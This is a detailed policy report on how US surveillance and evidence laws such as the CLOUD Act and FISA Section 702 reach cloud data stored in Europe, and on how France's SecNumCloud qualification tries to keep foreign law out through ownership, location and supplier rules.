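Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify categories of foreign intelligence that intelligence agencies may collect. A secret court reviews the certification and the accompanying procedures once a year, and the government can then direct providers to hand over the communications of people it selects. Each target must be a non-American whom the government reasonably believes to be abroad, but no judge approves individual targets. The agencies estimate that they had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

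Targets need not be suspected of a crime. Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign state that relates to the conduct of American foreign affairs. This category is almost unlimited, according to an expert opinion from the University of Cologne for the German interior ministry. A European trade official or an executive at a defence company could plausibly qualify as a target.

A provider can challenge a direction before the secret court. In 2022 a cloud data centre successfully argued that it was not the kind of communications provider the law covered, and a review court upheld the decision in 2023. Congress responded in 2024 by extending the definition to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht, a later restriction on the use of this definition is classified, so outsiders cannot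 determine exactly how far it extends.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but existing orders and directions remain binding until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center for Justice, an American advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a push to restore the power through the annual defence bill. The government has strong reasons to want it back because, by its own account, more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from 702 (Michigan Public, 2026).

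American agencies can also collect data abroad without involving the provider, under a presidential order, Executive Order 12333. They can do this by exploiting weaknesses in telecommunications systems, for example. The provider receives no legal demand to contest, so it defends against such collection with ordinary security.

### From an American parent to a Frankfurt server

Suppose American prosecutors investigate a German engineering firm for bribery. The firm rents storage from the German subsidiary of an American cloud provider, and the subsidiary keeps the files in Frankfurt. An American judge issues a warrant for the firm's account.

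The warrant clearly binds the American parent, which is within the court's jurisdiction. It is less clear whether the parent controls files held by a separate German company. American courts test for control by asking whether a company has either the legal right or the practical ability to obtain the documents, depending on the court. A 1959 appeals decision against a New York bank set a low threshold. The bank had enough control to produce a branch's records for the government if an officer could have them sent to head office for any business purpose. The Cologne opinion concludes that courts will generally treat a parent as controlling its subsidiary in this sense.

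The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2024) goes further and advises that a European company with an American parent cannot avoid the CLOUD Act. That is probably right for a normal subsidiary whose systems the parent administers. It is less certain where the parent has no technical access and the subsidiary's managers can lawfully refuse its instructions. Under German law, shareholders can instruct the managers of a GmbH, the usual form of subsidiary, but the managers need not obey an instruction to break the law. An American court using the practical test would have to decide whether the managers' refusal means the parent does not control the data, and it might suspect that the group had arranged the refusal to remove that control.

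An American warrant probably does not bind the German subsidiary directly. Swire and Daskal write that American courts have no mechanism to issue a warrant to a company outside the United States. But the courts can order the parent to instruct its subsidiary to hand over the files, and penalise the parent if the files do not arrive.

The data centre matters least, because the provider's staff can copy the files over the network. If the subsidiary rents space from a German landlord who supplies only the building, power and cooling, the landlord receives no order and probably could not read the disks. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire, 2020) accordingly treats control rather than location as decisive.

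Section 702 works in a similar way, but its reach over data stored in Europe is less certain. The Cologne opinion finds that it covers data stored in the United States wherever the company is based, while for servers abroad the American company's control matters. JD Supra's *The German DSK Expert Opinion on FISA*, which summarises earlier advice to Germany's data protection authorities, adds that the section may not apply if only non-Americans store the data outside the United States.

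European ownership does not always protect data from American orders. A European provider's American subsidiary can be ordered to produce any data it controls, including data held by its foreign parent (Global Data Review, 2019). A subsidiary's control over its parent's data is harder to establish than the reverse, since a sales office in Texas usually cannot order its headquarters in Paris to send files.

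Even a provider with no American office may come under American jurisdiction through its customers. In *Plixer v. Scrutinizer* (2018), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against a German software company that had no office or staff in the United States but had served 156 customers there through its website. The Cologne opinion relies on this case, though it wrongly attributes the ruling to the Supreme Court. The case was a private lawsuit about the company's own American business, so it only weakly supports the idea that an American prosecutor could demand a German hospital's files because the hospital's provider also has American customers.

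An Ontario court used the same logic in September 2025 when it ordered the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French provider, to hand over subscriber and account data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud argued that the subsidiary had no access to the data and that disclosure would break French law. It has applied for judicial review.

### Can European law be a defence?

The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask the court to cancel or change an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the foreign state has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, while the EU and its member states do not. The Cologne opinion concludes from this that German companies currently have no legal protection against these orders.

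CMS disagrees, arguing that a provider can still rely on comity, the older principle that courts should take other countries' laws into account. datenrecht notes that the CLOUD Act preserves this route. CMS adds that prosecutors seeking data abroad must first get approval from the Justice Department's international office. CMS is more convincing on whether a provider can object, but it knows of no cloud provider that has tested comity in court, so a customer would be unwise to depend on it.

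The nearest precedent is a 1968 case in which an American appeals court ordered a New York bank to produce records from its German branch, even though doing so might make the bank liable to its customer in Germany. The court weighed both countries' interests and the hardship to the bank, including the fact that it risked only a civil claim in Germany, not criminal punishment. Heavy European fines could therefore help a provider resist disclosure today, since a judge would have more hardship to weigh.

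Two EU rules create this conflict. The first, Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers personal data. A foreign court's order to transfer such data can be recognised or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one state asks another for evidence. A transfer may still be lawful on the GDPR's other grounds, but the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, sees few that would fit a CLOUD Act order, according to CMS's *EDPB rules on the CLOUD Act*. Fines for unlawful transfers can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

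Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data such as an engineering firm's drawings. Cloud providers must take adequate technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing this data where that would conflict with EU or national law. If no international agreement applies, a provider may comply with a foreign order only if the order is specific and gives reasons, and a court in the foreign country is able to review the provider's objection and consider the interests that EU law protects. The provider must then disclose as little data as it can, and must normally tell the customer first.

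An ordinary American search warrant might meet some of these conditions, but a section 702 direction would be less likely to, because the government selects the targets without individual court approval. The provider cannot use the GDPR as a defence against section 702 either. The statute applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law", and the Cologne opinion finds no right in it to object on the basis of foreign data protection law.

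The provider in the bribery example could therefore face penalties in the United States for refusing and in Europe for complying. It can ask the prosecutors to approach the customer or use the treaty channel, and it can go to court. If these fail, it has to choose which law to break. European law gives the provider a strong reason to resist an order, but does not prevent an administrator in Seattle from copying the files.

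### European states do it too

European authorities also demand data across borders. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied in every member state except Denmark since 18 August 2026, lets authorities in one state send a European Production Order directly to a provider's office or representative in another. Previously, they often had to ask the other state for help, which could take months (Orrick, *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence*, 2026).

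The regulation applies to providers that offer services in the EU, wherever they store the data or have their headquarters. A provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge or court must issue or approve orders for content, and these are generally limited to offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The provider can object that compliance would break a third country's law, and a court in the issuing state then decides.

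American providers may well use that objection. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids them to disclose the content of communications to foreign governments unless an agreement permits it. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) describes the resulting conflict with European orders and calls an agreement unlikely while transatlantic relations remain frozen. German and American prosecutors can therefore each issue a valid order that the other country's law forbids the provider to follow.

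Intelligence laws also apply abroad. *Comments to ANSSI on SecNumCloud* (2021), by the American software industry group BSA, pointed out that French law gives France's own intelligence services tasks outside the country. This weakens any claim that only the United States seeks data overseas. But the risks to a European ministry are still not equal, because it has to worry more about a foreign power learning its negotiating position than about a French or German judge ordering evidence in a fraud case.

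### How often does it happen?

Published figures suggest that American criminal investigators rarely obtain European companies' files from the large cloud providers. Microsoft's report for the second half of 2024, cited by CMS, counts 173 law enforcement requests worldwide concerning business cloud customers. Microsoft gave American authorities content that five non-American business customers had stored outside the United States, but none of those customers were in the EU or the associated EFTA countries. Amazon reports that it has not given the American government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States since it began counting in 2020.

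These figures come from companies with an interest in reassuring customers, though a false statement would be risky for them. Microsoft's numbers cover law enforcement, so they exclude surveillance under section 702. The total of 349,823 intelligence targets is worldwide and does not show how many had data in Europe. The evidence therefore supports a low estimate of how often foreign governments reach data stored in Europe for criminal investigations, but it is too thin to support much of an estimate for intelligence.

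In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the agreement of the French authorities. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. SimpleTech's *Your Data Has Left the Building*, a page critical of American AI services, treats the testimony as confirmation that storing data in Europe does not guarantee sovereignty. That reading is fair, but the testimony is not evidence that disclosures are common.

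In *Cloud* (2024), the French data protection authority (CNIL) describes the risk of disclosure through an American parent company as generally limited, but recommends providers subject only to European law for large health databases, criminal records and data about children. This seems sensible for a risk that is small but hard to measure, because a single disclosure from a national health database would do far more damage than one from a shop's stock list.

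### The prosecutor's email account

A government can also make a provider stop serving someone. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss service.

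Microsoft disputes the broader claim that it cut off the court. The company said it never stopped or suspended services to the court itself, and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, Khan. In both accounts, Khan lost access to Microsoft's services, but it is unclear from either who made the final decision and how much choice the court had.

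SoftwareSeni's *What the US CLOUD Act Actually Does to Data Stored in Europe*, a vendor's article, discusses the case as part of the CLOUD Act problem, but the case arose under sanctions law. The CLOUD Act deals with preserving and disclosing data, whereas sanctions forbid companies to provide services to named people. A customer outside the reach of the CLOUD Act could therefore still lose its service because of sanctions. Other legal powers can also cut off a service, as happened when an American AI model was abruptly suspended in June 2026. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* links that suspension to the debate over European control.

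### What encryption can and cannot do

Cloud providers often present encryption as the answer to foreign orders. It can be a good answer to disclosure, depending on who is able to use the keys:

| Arrangement | What the provider could disclose | Could the provider stop the service? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider holds the keys | Readable files, plus account and connection records | Yes |
| The customer supplies a key, but the provider's systems use it | Usually readable files, plus the same records | Yes |
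| The customer keeps the key and decrypts only on its own machines | Encrypted files, plus the same records | Yes |
| Confidential computing, with keys released only to a program the customer has checked | Encrypted files, plus the same records, if the hardware and program work as intended | Yes |

The second arrangement, which providers market as "bring your own key", causes the most confusion. If the provider's software can decrypt a file whenever the customer opens it, the provider may also be able to decrypt it for an investigator, even though customers may assume that nobody else can use a key they created. A C5 report should show whether the provider is able to do this.

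If the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider can hand over only encrypted data. CMS notes that the CLOUD Act neither lets the US government force providers to decrypt data nor requires providers to be able to decrypt it. The Cologne opinion agrees that a provider without the keys probably lacks the necessary control over the data, but is more doubtful that this arrangement keeps the data out of reach. American courts can punish companies that fail to preserve evidence they know to be relevant, so a provider that deliberately gives up its access to the data may risk fines or criminal penalties.

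That warning is most convincing for a provider that changes its systems after an investigation has begun, and less so if the customer encrypted the files before uploading them and the provider never had the key. Any penalties would fall on the provider and would not make the files readable. Investigators with jurisdiction over the customer could still demand the key from it.

Customer-held keys work well for backups and archives, which only need to be stored. They are much less practical for a patient database that staff search all day, because ordinary software has to decrypt records before it can process them. Confidential computing reduces this problem, but the customer has to check the program and hardware before releasing the key, and must trust the chip maker, which is often American. A flaw in the chip, or a program that sends its results somewhere unprotected, could still expose the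 data.

Neither method protects against a shutdown, because the provider can cut off the service without a key. Confidential computing can add a dependency, since the customer may need the chip maker's certificates to check that the hardware is genuine. A customer that fears losing its service needs a recent copy of its data with another provider, the keys to read it, and software that will run there.

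## How does SecNumCloud try to keep foreign law out?

SecNumCloud tries to keep foreign law out by restricting who owns the cloud provider, where its administrators work and what its foreign suppliers can access. These rules are meant to ensure that no company able to retrieve the data is under the jurisdiction of foreign courts. Most of them are in requirement 19.6, which covers protection against non-European law.

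The rules treat all states outside the EU alike, whether allies or rivals. Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, defended this approach under oath before a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026. He argued that technology choices last 20 or 30 years and that nobody can guarantee today's alliances for that long (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). ANSSI therefore considers what a foreign state could do rather than what it intends to do.

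### Is version 3.2 still current?

ANSSI published a draft for comment in July 2014, used version 2.0 for a trial in 2015 and issued the first applicable version, 3.0, in December 2016. Version 3.1 took account of the GDPR and dropped the mention of an "advanced" level of qualification. ANSSI's history dates version 3.1 to June 2016, which must be a misprint because that is before version 3.0. Foreign law became the main subject only with version 3.2, on 8 March 2022.

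Version 3.2 was still in use in December 2026. In August, a prime ministerial order had made it compulsory for the state's most sensitive data in private clouds (Boero, *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire pour les données*, 2026). On 1 December, Free Pro, the business arm of the French telecoms group Iliad, announced that it had qualified under the same version (Le Monde Informatique, *Free Pro décroche SecNumCloud 3.2 pour son cloud privé*, 2026). A revision seems likely at some point, because Strubel agreed that ANSSI's certification work must take account of AI that finds software flaws, but he did not announce a draft or a date.

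### Ordinary security and location

Strubel says SecNumCloud has 1,200 control points, including the non-technical ones. The technical chapters follow the structure of an annex to ISO/IEC 27001, a standard that C5 also uses, but ANSSI adds its own requirements. The chapters cover access rights, encryption, buildings, daily operations, networks, software development, suppliers, incidents and continuity. For example, the provider must vet staff with powerful administrator rights more closely than other staff and keep its own administration interfaces off public networks.

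SecNumCloud requires providers to store and process customer data in the EU, along with technical data such as logs, access settings and administrators' identities. Providers must also administer and monitor the service from inside the EU, since administrators elsewhere could copy files remotely.

The evaluation centre LSTI describes the permitted area as France or the European Economic Area in *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*. ANSSI's narrower wording limits it to the EU. A data centre in Oslo would not meet ANSSI's rule, because Norway belongs to the Economic Area but not to the EU.

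As an exception, providers may offer customer support from outside the EU if they list the operations involved and supervise them from inside the EU. Before a support engineer in Texas can see customer data, the customer must explicitly consent. The engineer must work through a secure gateway while a vetted colleague watches in real time and can block any action. The provider must log the session and withdraw access afterwards. These safeguards make secret copying difficult, but the engineer can still read whatever appears on the screen.

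### Who may own the provider?

Under clause (a) of requirement 19.6, the provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU member state. This excludes an American company that rents a data centre in France, but it would not exclude the company's French subsidiary, which could have all three in Paris.

Clause (b) is meant to exclude subsidiaries whose foreign parent could order them to hand over data, as an American parent might under a CLOUD Act warrant. No single entity based outside the EU may hold more than 24 per cent of the provider's capital or voting rights, directly or indirectly, and all such entities together may not hold more than 39 per cent. They also may not have a veto or the right to appoint most members of a management or supervisory body, whether through a contract or the company's statutes.

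Suppose three non-EU investors hold 20, 15 and 10 per cent of a provider. Each is below the individual cap, but their combined 45 per cent exceeds the collective one. They would have to sell at least six points to EU investors. Other combinations turn out as follows:

| Non-EU holdings | Combined | Special rights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 15% and 10% | 45% | None | Fails the collective cap |
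| 20%, 15% and 4% | 39% | None | Passes |
| 25% | 25% | None | Fails the individual cap |
| 15% | 15% | Veto over the budget | Fails because of the veto |
| 15% | 15% | Appoints two of seven directors | Passes |

The provider fails because the investor with a veto, despite holding only 15 per cent, could block the budget until the managers did what it wanted. The provider would pass if the shareholders removed the veto from their agreement, even if no one sold any shares.

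Voting rights can also change the result, because French companies often give long-standing shareholders double votes. If an American investor holds 20 of 100 shares and is the only shareholder with double votes, it has 40 of 120 votes, or a third. Its stake is then within the limit on capital but over the limit on voting rights.

ANSSI does not explain why it chose 24 and 39 per cent. French company law presumes that a shareholder controls a company if it has more than 40 per cent of the votes and nobody else has more, so ANSSI may have set the 39 per cent collective cap just below that threshold. Under that cap, the three investors could not reach the threshold even if they voted together.

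Clause (b) covers indirect holdings but gives no formula for counting them. If an American fund owns 60 per cent of a Luxembourg company that owns 30 per cent of the provider, multiplying the two gives the fund 18 per cent, which is within the limit. But the fund controls the Luxembourg company and can probably direct its entire 30 per cent stake, which would exceed it. Counting the full 30 per cent fits the clause's purpose better.

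For companies listed on a stock exchange, ANSSI counts only the foreign holders that have declared their stakes under the French rules on large shareholdings. Those rules start at 5 per cent, so dozens of American funds with 2 per cent each might not count. The concession is sensible because a listed company can't easily trace every share, and scattered investors rarely control the company. A qualified provider could therefore have mostly non-European shareholders.

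### What may foreign suppliers do?

Hardly any cloud provider makes all its own software and equipment. Under clause (c), a supplier based outside the EU, or owned or controlled by a company based there, must have no technical means of obtaining the data in the service. This covers customers' files and technical data that contain information about customers. The clause is meant to stop a foreign court from using a supplier to obtain data it can't get from the provider.

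Denying a supplier access to data protects the data better than a contractual promise not to disclose it, because a court can order the supplier to break the promise. A supplier without access has nothing to hand over. An American database maker can therefore send its software to a French provider whose own staff install it, but it could not run a monitoring service in Virginia that receives the provider's logs.

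Data centre buildings can raise the same problem. A provider's presentation slides, published by the French security association OSSIR, list access by third parties from outside the EU among ANSSI's main concerns, with data centres as an example. A provider that rents space from an American-owned landlord would need to keep the landlord's staff away from any disks they could read.

Clause (d) deals with the power to switch a service off. A supplier covered by clause (c) must guarantee that the provider can continue to operate autonomously, or must itself have SecNumCloud qualification. The provider is autonomous if it can maintain the service with its own skills or with help available from at least two other companies. A foreign government should then be unable to bring down the cloud by ordering one supplier to stop work.

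ANSSI does not require the two maintenance companies to be European, so both could be American, and a single American sanctions order could stop both. It would be safer for the provider to develop the skills to do the maintenance itself, although this takes longer.

### What if the provider changes later?

Under clause (e), the service must respect fundamental rights and EU values such as democracy and the rule of law. When judging this, assessors may consider the provider's links with a foreign government or public body. The clause seems aimed at influence that does not appear in the share register, for example when a foreign ministry is a provider's largest customer. It leaves more to judgement than the ownership caps, so its result is harder for a provider to predict.

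Clause (f) gives the provider one month to formally inform customers of any legal, organisational or technical change that could affect its compliance with 19.6. A provider therefore cannot qualify under European owners and then sell itself to an American company without telling its customers. The provider must also report a change of owner to ANSSI without delay. If the service loses its qualification, customers can end their contracts without penalty, though they still have to find another provider and move their data.

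### How does a provider qualify?

The procedure has four stages, which ANSSI's *Processus de qualification d'un service* (2017) sets out in detail:

1. **Application.** The provider submits a file, and ANSSI appoints an officer to examine it. If ANSSI has not replied within two months, it has refused the application.
2. **Evaluation strategy.** The provider and the officer agree what to examine, who will do it and how. Evaluation cannot begin until ANSSI accepts this plan.
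3. **Evaluation.** An evaluation centre such as LSTI compares the service with the requirements and records any failures. ANSSI can ask for more tests or a plan to correct problems.
4. **Decision.** ANSSI's director general grants or refuses qualification on behalf of the prime minister. The director general can also approve fewer types of service than the provider applied for.

Before the evaluation, the provider must pay a qualified security auditor for an initial review, so the evaluation centre has more than the provider's claims to start from. The review includes trying to break into the administration interfaces that customers use. For finished software, the auditor also attacks the users' interface and examines the source code of the security functions.

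Customers learn less about the findings than they would under C5. The evaluator sends its report to ANSSI, and the provider receives it only with ANSSI's agreement. The report is marked at least "Diffusion Restreinte", the French label for restricted distribution. ANSSI's published decision on S3NS, Thales's cloud built on Google technology, is three pages long. The *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) confirms that the service meets SecNumCloud version 3.2 and that the qualification is valid for three years, but it does not describe individual tests or deviations.

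A SecNumCloud qualification lasts at most three years. Under ANSSI's *Portées de qualification des services* (2019), the agency must receive a surveillance audit report within a year of its decision, and it can order extra checks. The provider must also commission an audit from a qualified security auditor every year. ANSSI also gives each qualified service a colour. Green means ANSSI recommends the service for new projects, orange means existing customers can stay but new ones should look elsewhere, and red means customers should start to leave. Services of all three colours are qualified, so buyers should check the colour as well as the SecNumCloud label.

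ANSSI charges nothing for its own work, but the provider pays the evaluators. In 2019 ANSSI estimated 34 to 60 person-days for the first evaluation, a third of that for a surveillance audit and two-thirds for renewal. A first evaluation and one surveillance audit would therefore take about 45 to 80 person-days. The figure is probably higher now, because the estimate predates version 3.2 and LSTI reports spending substantially more time on audits since it adopted ANSSI's evaluation grid. The estimate also excludes the provider's own preparation, including any changes to its systems.

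The time needed is also hard to predict. *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal* (Boero, 2026) reports that Free Pro needed more than two years. At Strubel's hearing, the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, mentioned six months to qualify a new offering, though the two figures may not cover the same stages. ANSSI has published the evaluation grid, which should at least help applicants test themselves before they apply. Previously they could not see the grid until ANSSI had accepted their application.

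### Does qualification give immunity?

French officials have described SecNumCloud's effect in stronger and weaker terms. In one written reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the government promised "immunity" for sensitive data from laws with extraterritorial reach. In another, it said the scheme provides that cloud operators are not subject to such laws. ANSSI's decision on S3NS attests only to "protection", and Strubel calls SecNumCloud the highest level of guarantee available today.

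"Protection" from foreign law is a more accurate description of SecNumCloud qualification than "immunity", because ANSSI itself requires each provider to list the remaining risks from non-European laws that allow the collection of customers' data without their consent. Customers can ask to see the provider's assessment of these risks.

France also cannot decide whom an American court treats as within its jurisdiction. That depends partly on the provider's own business abroad, which the ownership caps do not cover. A French company with only French shareholders can still sell services to customers in Chicago.

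**An American subsidiary** remains a possible route for foreign orders, because requirement 19.6 does not forbid a provider to own one. If the subsidiary helps to run the qualified service, clause (c) should deny it technical access to the data, which would make an order against it much less useful. But a court might still press the subsidiary to get the data from its parent. The Ontario order against OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary shows that courts outside the EU are willing to try this, even when the subsidiary denies having access. Customers who worry about this can ask the provider which foreign companies it owns and what data those companies can reach.

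**American staff** raise a smaller risk. An American citizen who administers servers from Lyon satisfies the location rule, because the rule concerns where people work, not their nationality. American courts can summon citizens who live abroad, so in principle they could order the employee personally to hand over customer data. Such orders would probably rarely succeed, since the employee has no right to take the data and has signed a confidentiality agreement. The provider's checks and logs would make secret copying riskier, but not impossible.

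**American software** is the largest remaining dependence. In *Compte rendu n° 35*, Strubel says that every qualified service uses some non-European technology, such as operating systems, databases or the software that creates virtual machines. *Les constats multiples d'une souveraineté numérique déficiente* (2023) had already counted three qualified infrastructure services, as of July 2023, that were built on VMware, an American product. The provider in the OSSIR slides also used VMware, but was seeking qualification for a new service based on the open-source alternative xcp-ng.

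Strubel argues that the origin of each component matters less than who operates it. If a European provider runs the software and the supplier has neither access to the data nor a part in daily operations, an American order to the supplier cannot immediately expose the files or stop the service. This argument is convincing for software already installed, as long as the provider controls it. It is less convincing for updates, because the supplier could send one with a hidden weakness. At S3NS, French staff can inspect the source code and test each update, but Strubel conceded that inspection does not find every flaw.

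### What ANSSI does not promise

Strubel told the inquiry that SecNumCloud relies on the provider to protect data from others, which is why the provider must be European. The scheme does not protect data from the provider itself.

Strubel does not think that encryption removes the need to trust the operator. He told the inquiry that encryption does not protect against the CLOUD Act because the cloud needs the key to process the data. He also does not consider confidential computing reliable or widely usable enough to replace trust in the provider. His objection is strong for data in constant use, but too broad if it includes backups that only the customer can decrypt.

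The ownership rules also do not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking in. ANSSI's *SecNumCloud pour les fournisseurs de services cloud* describes the scheme as ensuring robustness against the most common cyberattacks, but a well-funded intelligence service may use uncommon ones. ANSSI also warns customers that virtual machines isolate them from one another less well than physically separate equipment would.

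ANSSI also has no solution to a long interruption of updates, though Strubel believes the rules prevent an immediate shutdown. If American suppliers stopped sending updates, a qualified cloud could keep running for a while, but attackers would continue to find flaws that the provider might be unable to fix. Strubel told the inquiry that nobody currently has a solution to a general cut-off from American or Chinese technology, and that Europe's position would quickly become untenable.

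ANSSI also requires the provider to keep its software licences valid for as long as it offers the service. If such a cut-off forced an American supplier to withdraw a licence, the provider could no longer meet that requirement, even if it still had the skills to run the software. ANSSI advises customers to include a contract clause that makes it easier to switch to another cloud technology, but this helps only if the other cloud does not depend on the same supplier.

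## Who must use SecNumCloud, and which clouds have qualified?

French state bodies must use a SecNumCloud-qualified service if they entrust particularly sensitive data to a private company's cloud. This duty began as a prime minister's instruction in 2021 and became binding law in stages between 2024 and 2026. Applying is still voluntary for providers, but those without the qualification now lose part of the state's business.

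### From doctrine to law

Circular 6282-SG of 5 July 2021 set out the "Cloud au centre" (cloud at the centre) doctrine, which made the cloud the normal choice for new government systems and added conditions for sensitive data. A circular is an instruction to officials, and a later prime minister can replace it without asking parliament.

Since a 2023 revision, the doctrine has required a qualified service only for data that meet two tests, according to an Assemblée nationale hearing transcript. The data must fall under a legal duty of secrecy, and a breach must be likely to harm public order, public security, people's health or lives, or intellectual property. A list of police informants would meet both tests. An ordinary tax return meets the first, because tax secrecy protects it, but a breach would probably not endanger anyone. Deputies heard that ministries had no common approach to drawing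 such distinctions, so two ministries could classify similar files differently.

Parliament then wrote the principle into Article 31 of the SREN law of 21 May 2024, on securing and regulating the digital space. The article applies to state administrations, state operators (public bodies that carry out tasks for the state) and certain public interest groups. It also counts data needed for the state's essential tasks, such as national security, as particularly sensitive. But the article needed a decree to take full effect, and a later text from the Assemblée nationale criticised the delay in issuing it.

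In the meantime, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu issued another circular on 5 February 2026. It ranked digital sovereignty second among the aims of state digital purchasing, after operational performance, and restated the SecNumCloud requirement for particularly sensitive data, including health data (Mondaq).

Lecornu signed the missing decree, number 2026-272, on 14 April 2026, almost two years after the law. Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services* lists six public interest groups that the decree brings under Article 31, including the digital health agency, the secure data access centre and the body that runs the national register of social housing applications. The decree requires ANSSI to write a reference framework covering encryption, physical security, data location, access by third-country authorities and the use of French, among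 other subjects.

The August order on SecNumCloud 3.2 followed, and took effect ten days before 1 September, according to Boero (2026) in *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud*. Boero says the order covers data in the "private cloud", which can mislead because the term usually means machines reserved for a single customer. The decree concerns clouds run by private companies, whether or not customers share the machines.

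A provider can also comply by holding an equivalent certification from the EU or the European Economic Area. The future EU scheme, EUCS, would probably not satisfy the French rules on access by foreign authorities if it covers only technical security, as the Commission now wants.

### Exemptions and other duties

The decree allows exemptions for projects that were already under way with a non-compliant provider. If no compliant French service is available, the exemption lasts one year and is renewable. Once such a service becomes available, the exemption can last at most 18 months.

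Suppose a ministry keeps its case files on an American cloud and uses that provider's own database software. If no qualified French cloud can run the system, the ministry can renew its exemption each year. If a French provider later gets a suitable database service qualified, the ministry has up to 18 months to move. It therefore matters a great deal who decides whether a service is suitable, because a ministry that would rather stay on the American cloud has a reason to describe its needs so narrowly that no French service meets them.

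Article 31 does not cover local authorities, although a bill in parliament would extend the duty to them. For now, a city council can put its residents' files on an unqualified cloud if data protection law allows it.

Other rules apply to organisations outside the state. Strubel, ANSSI's head, told the Assemblée nationale that "operators of vital importance", such as major energy and transport companies, must use SecNumCloud for any critical system they put in the cloud. For their other systems, he advised them to identify sensitive data, avoid concentrating it in one place and keep it away from services subject to extraterritorial law. According to LSTI, the platforms that French businesses use for electronic invoicing must also choose a qualified host if they rent cloud services. The qualification is therefore now used for ordinary commercial invoices as well as state secrets and hospital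 records.

### Which services have qualified?

About 20 providers probably held a SecNumCloud qualification in December 2026. The figure given at the hearing that described the 2023 tests was 17, and at least three companies have announced qualifications since. The estimate assumes that the 17 did not include these companies and that no provider has dropped out. ANSSI's *Catalogue produits et services qualifiés agréés certifiés* (2025) dates from June 2025, so it is too old to confirm the number.

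Several providers announced SecNumCloud qualifications soon after the August order. LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud : le cloud public d'OVHcloud et l'IaaS de Numspot obtiennent la qualification* (2026) reported two on the same day, for OVHcloud's public cloud and Numspot's infrastructure service. The hosting company Ecritel presented its backup service as the first of its kind to qualify (Boero, 2026, *Ecritel décroche la qualification SecNumCloud de l'ANSSI*). Free Pro is aiming its new private cloud at public administrations, health care and large companies (Ducellier, 2026, *Le cloud privé de Free Pro obtient la qualification SecNumCloud 3.2*). Orange Business, which already had a qualified service, added one on dedicated infrastructure (Le Monde Informatique, *Orange muscle son offre SecNumCloud*).

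The main examples are below. A public cloud is one in which customers share the provider's machines.

| Provider | Qualified service | Layer or type | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outscale (Dassault Systèmes) | Outscale cloud | Public cloud | 2019 |
| Cloud Temple | Secure Temple | Infrastructure | 2025 decision |
| Cloud Temple | OpenShift platform | Platform | 2025 decision |
| S3NS | Cloud de confiance | Infrastructure, containers and platform | 17 December 2025 |
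| OVHcloud | SNC Cloud Platform | Public cloud | Announced 1 September 2026 |
| NumSpot | Infrastructure service | Infrastructure | Reported 1 September 2026 |
| Ecritel | Private cloud and backup | Private cloud and backup | Reported 28 September 2026 |
| Free Pro | Dedicated Secure Cloud | Private cloud | Reported 1 December 2026 |

State buyers have had trouble finding these services. Philippe Miltin, who runs Outscale, complained in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2026) that the catalogues of public purchasing bodies do not clearly separate clouds that satisfy the SREN law from those that don't. He suggested a section for SecNumCloud services. This would help Outscale too, but his complaint is reasonable because a buyer could choose a non-compliant service and break the law without realising it.

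Customers who want to run AI models should check that a provider's qualification covers the particular chips and AI software they want to rent. Large models usually need accelerators, specialised chips that perform many calculations at once, and a qualification for "infrastructure" may not cover every kind of machine a provider rents out. ANSSI's decision on S3NS mentions neither accelerators nor AI services. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes managed AI services as a later extension. NumSpot's executive chairman, Éric Haddad, told the inquiry that AI processors were extremely scarce and that the company was preparing to use specialised clusters of them.

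### S3NS: Google's technology under French operation

S3NS is the main test of whether a European company can run an American hyperscaler's cloud while keeping the hyperscaler from accessing the data. Its qualified service covers more than 20 products. Thales describes S3NS as a joint venture with Google that has nearly 200 employees in France. ANSSI lists the provider as Thales Cloud Sécurisé, a company registered in Paris. Thales doesn't give the ownership split, but under the SecNumCloud caps Google can hold at most 24 per cent.

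Google supplies the software and technology, and S3NS runs the data centres and cloud infrastructure. In an ordinary Google data centre, Google does both. S3NS's technical and security director, Victor Vuillard, says that S3NS controls operations, data location and access, and that Google helped remove dependencies on the rest of Google's network. S3NS monitors the service's security from its own centre, and Thales monitors it from a second one.

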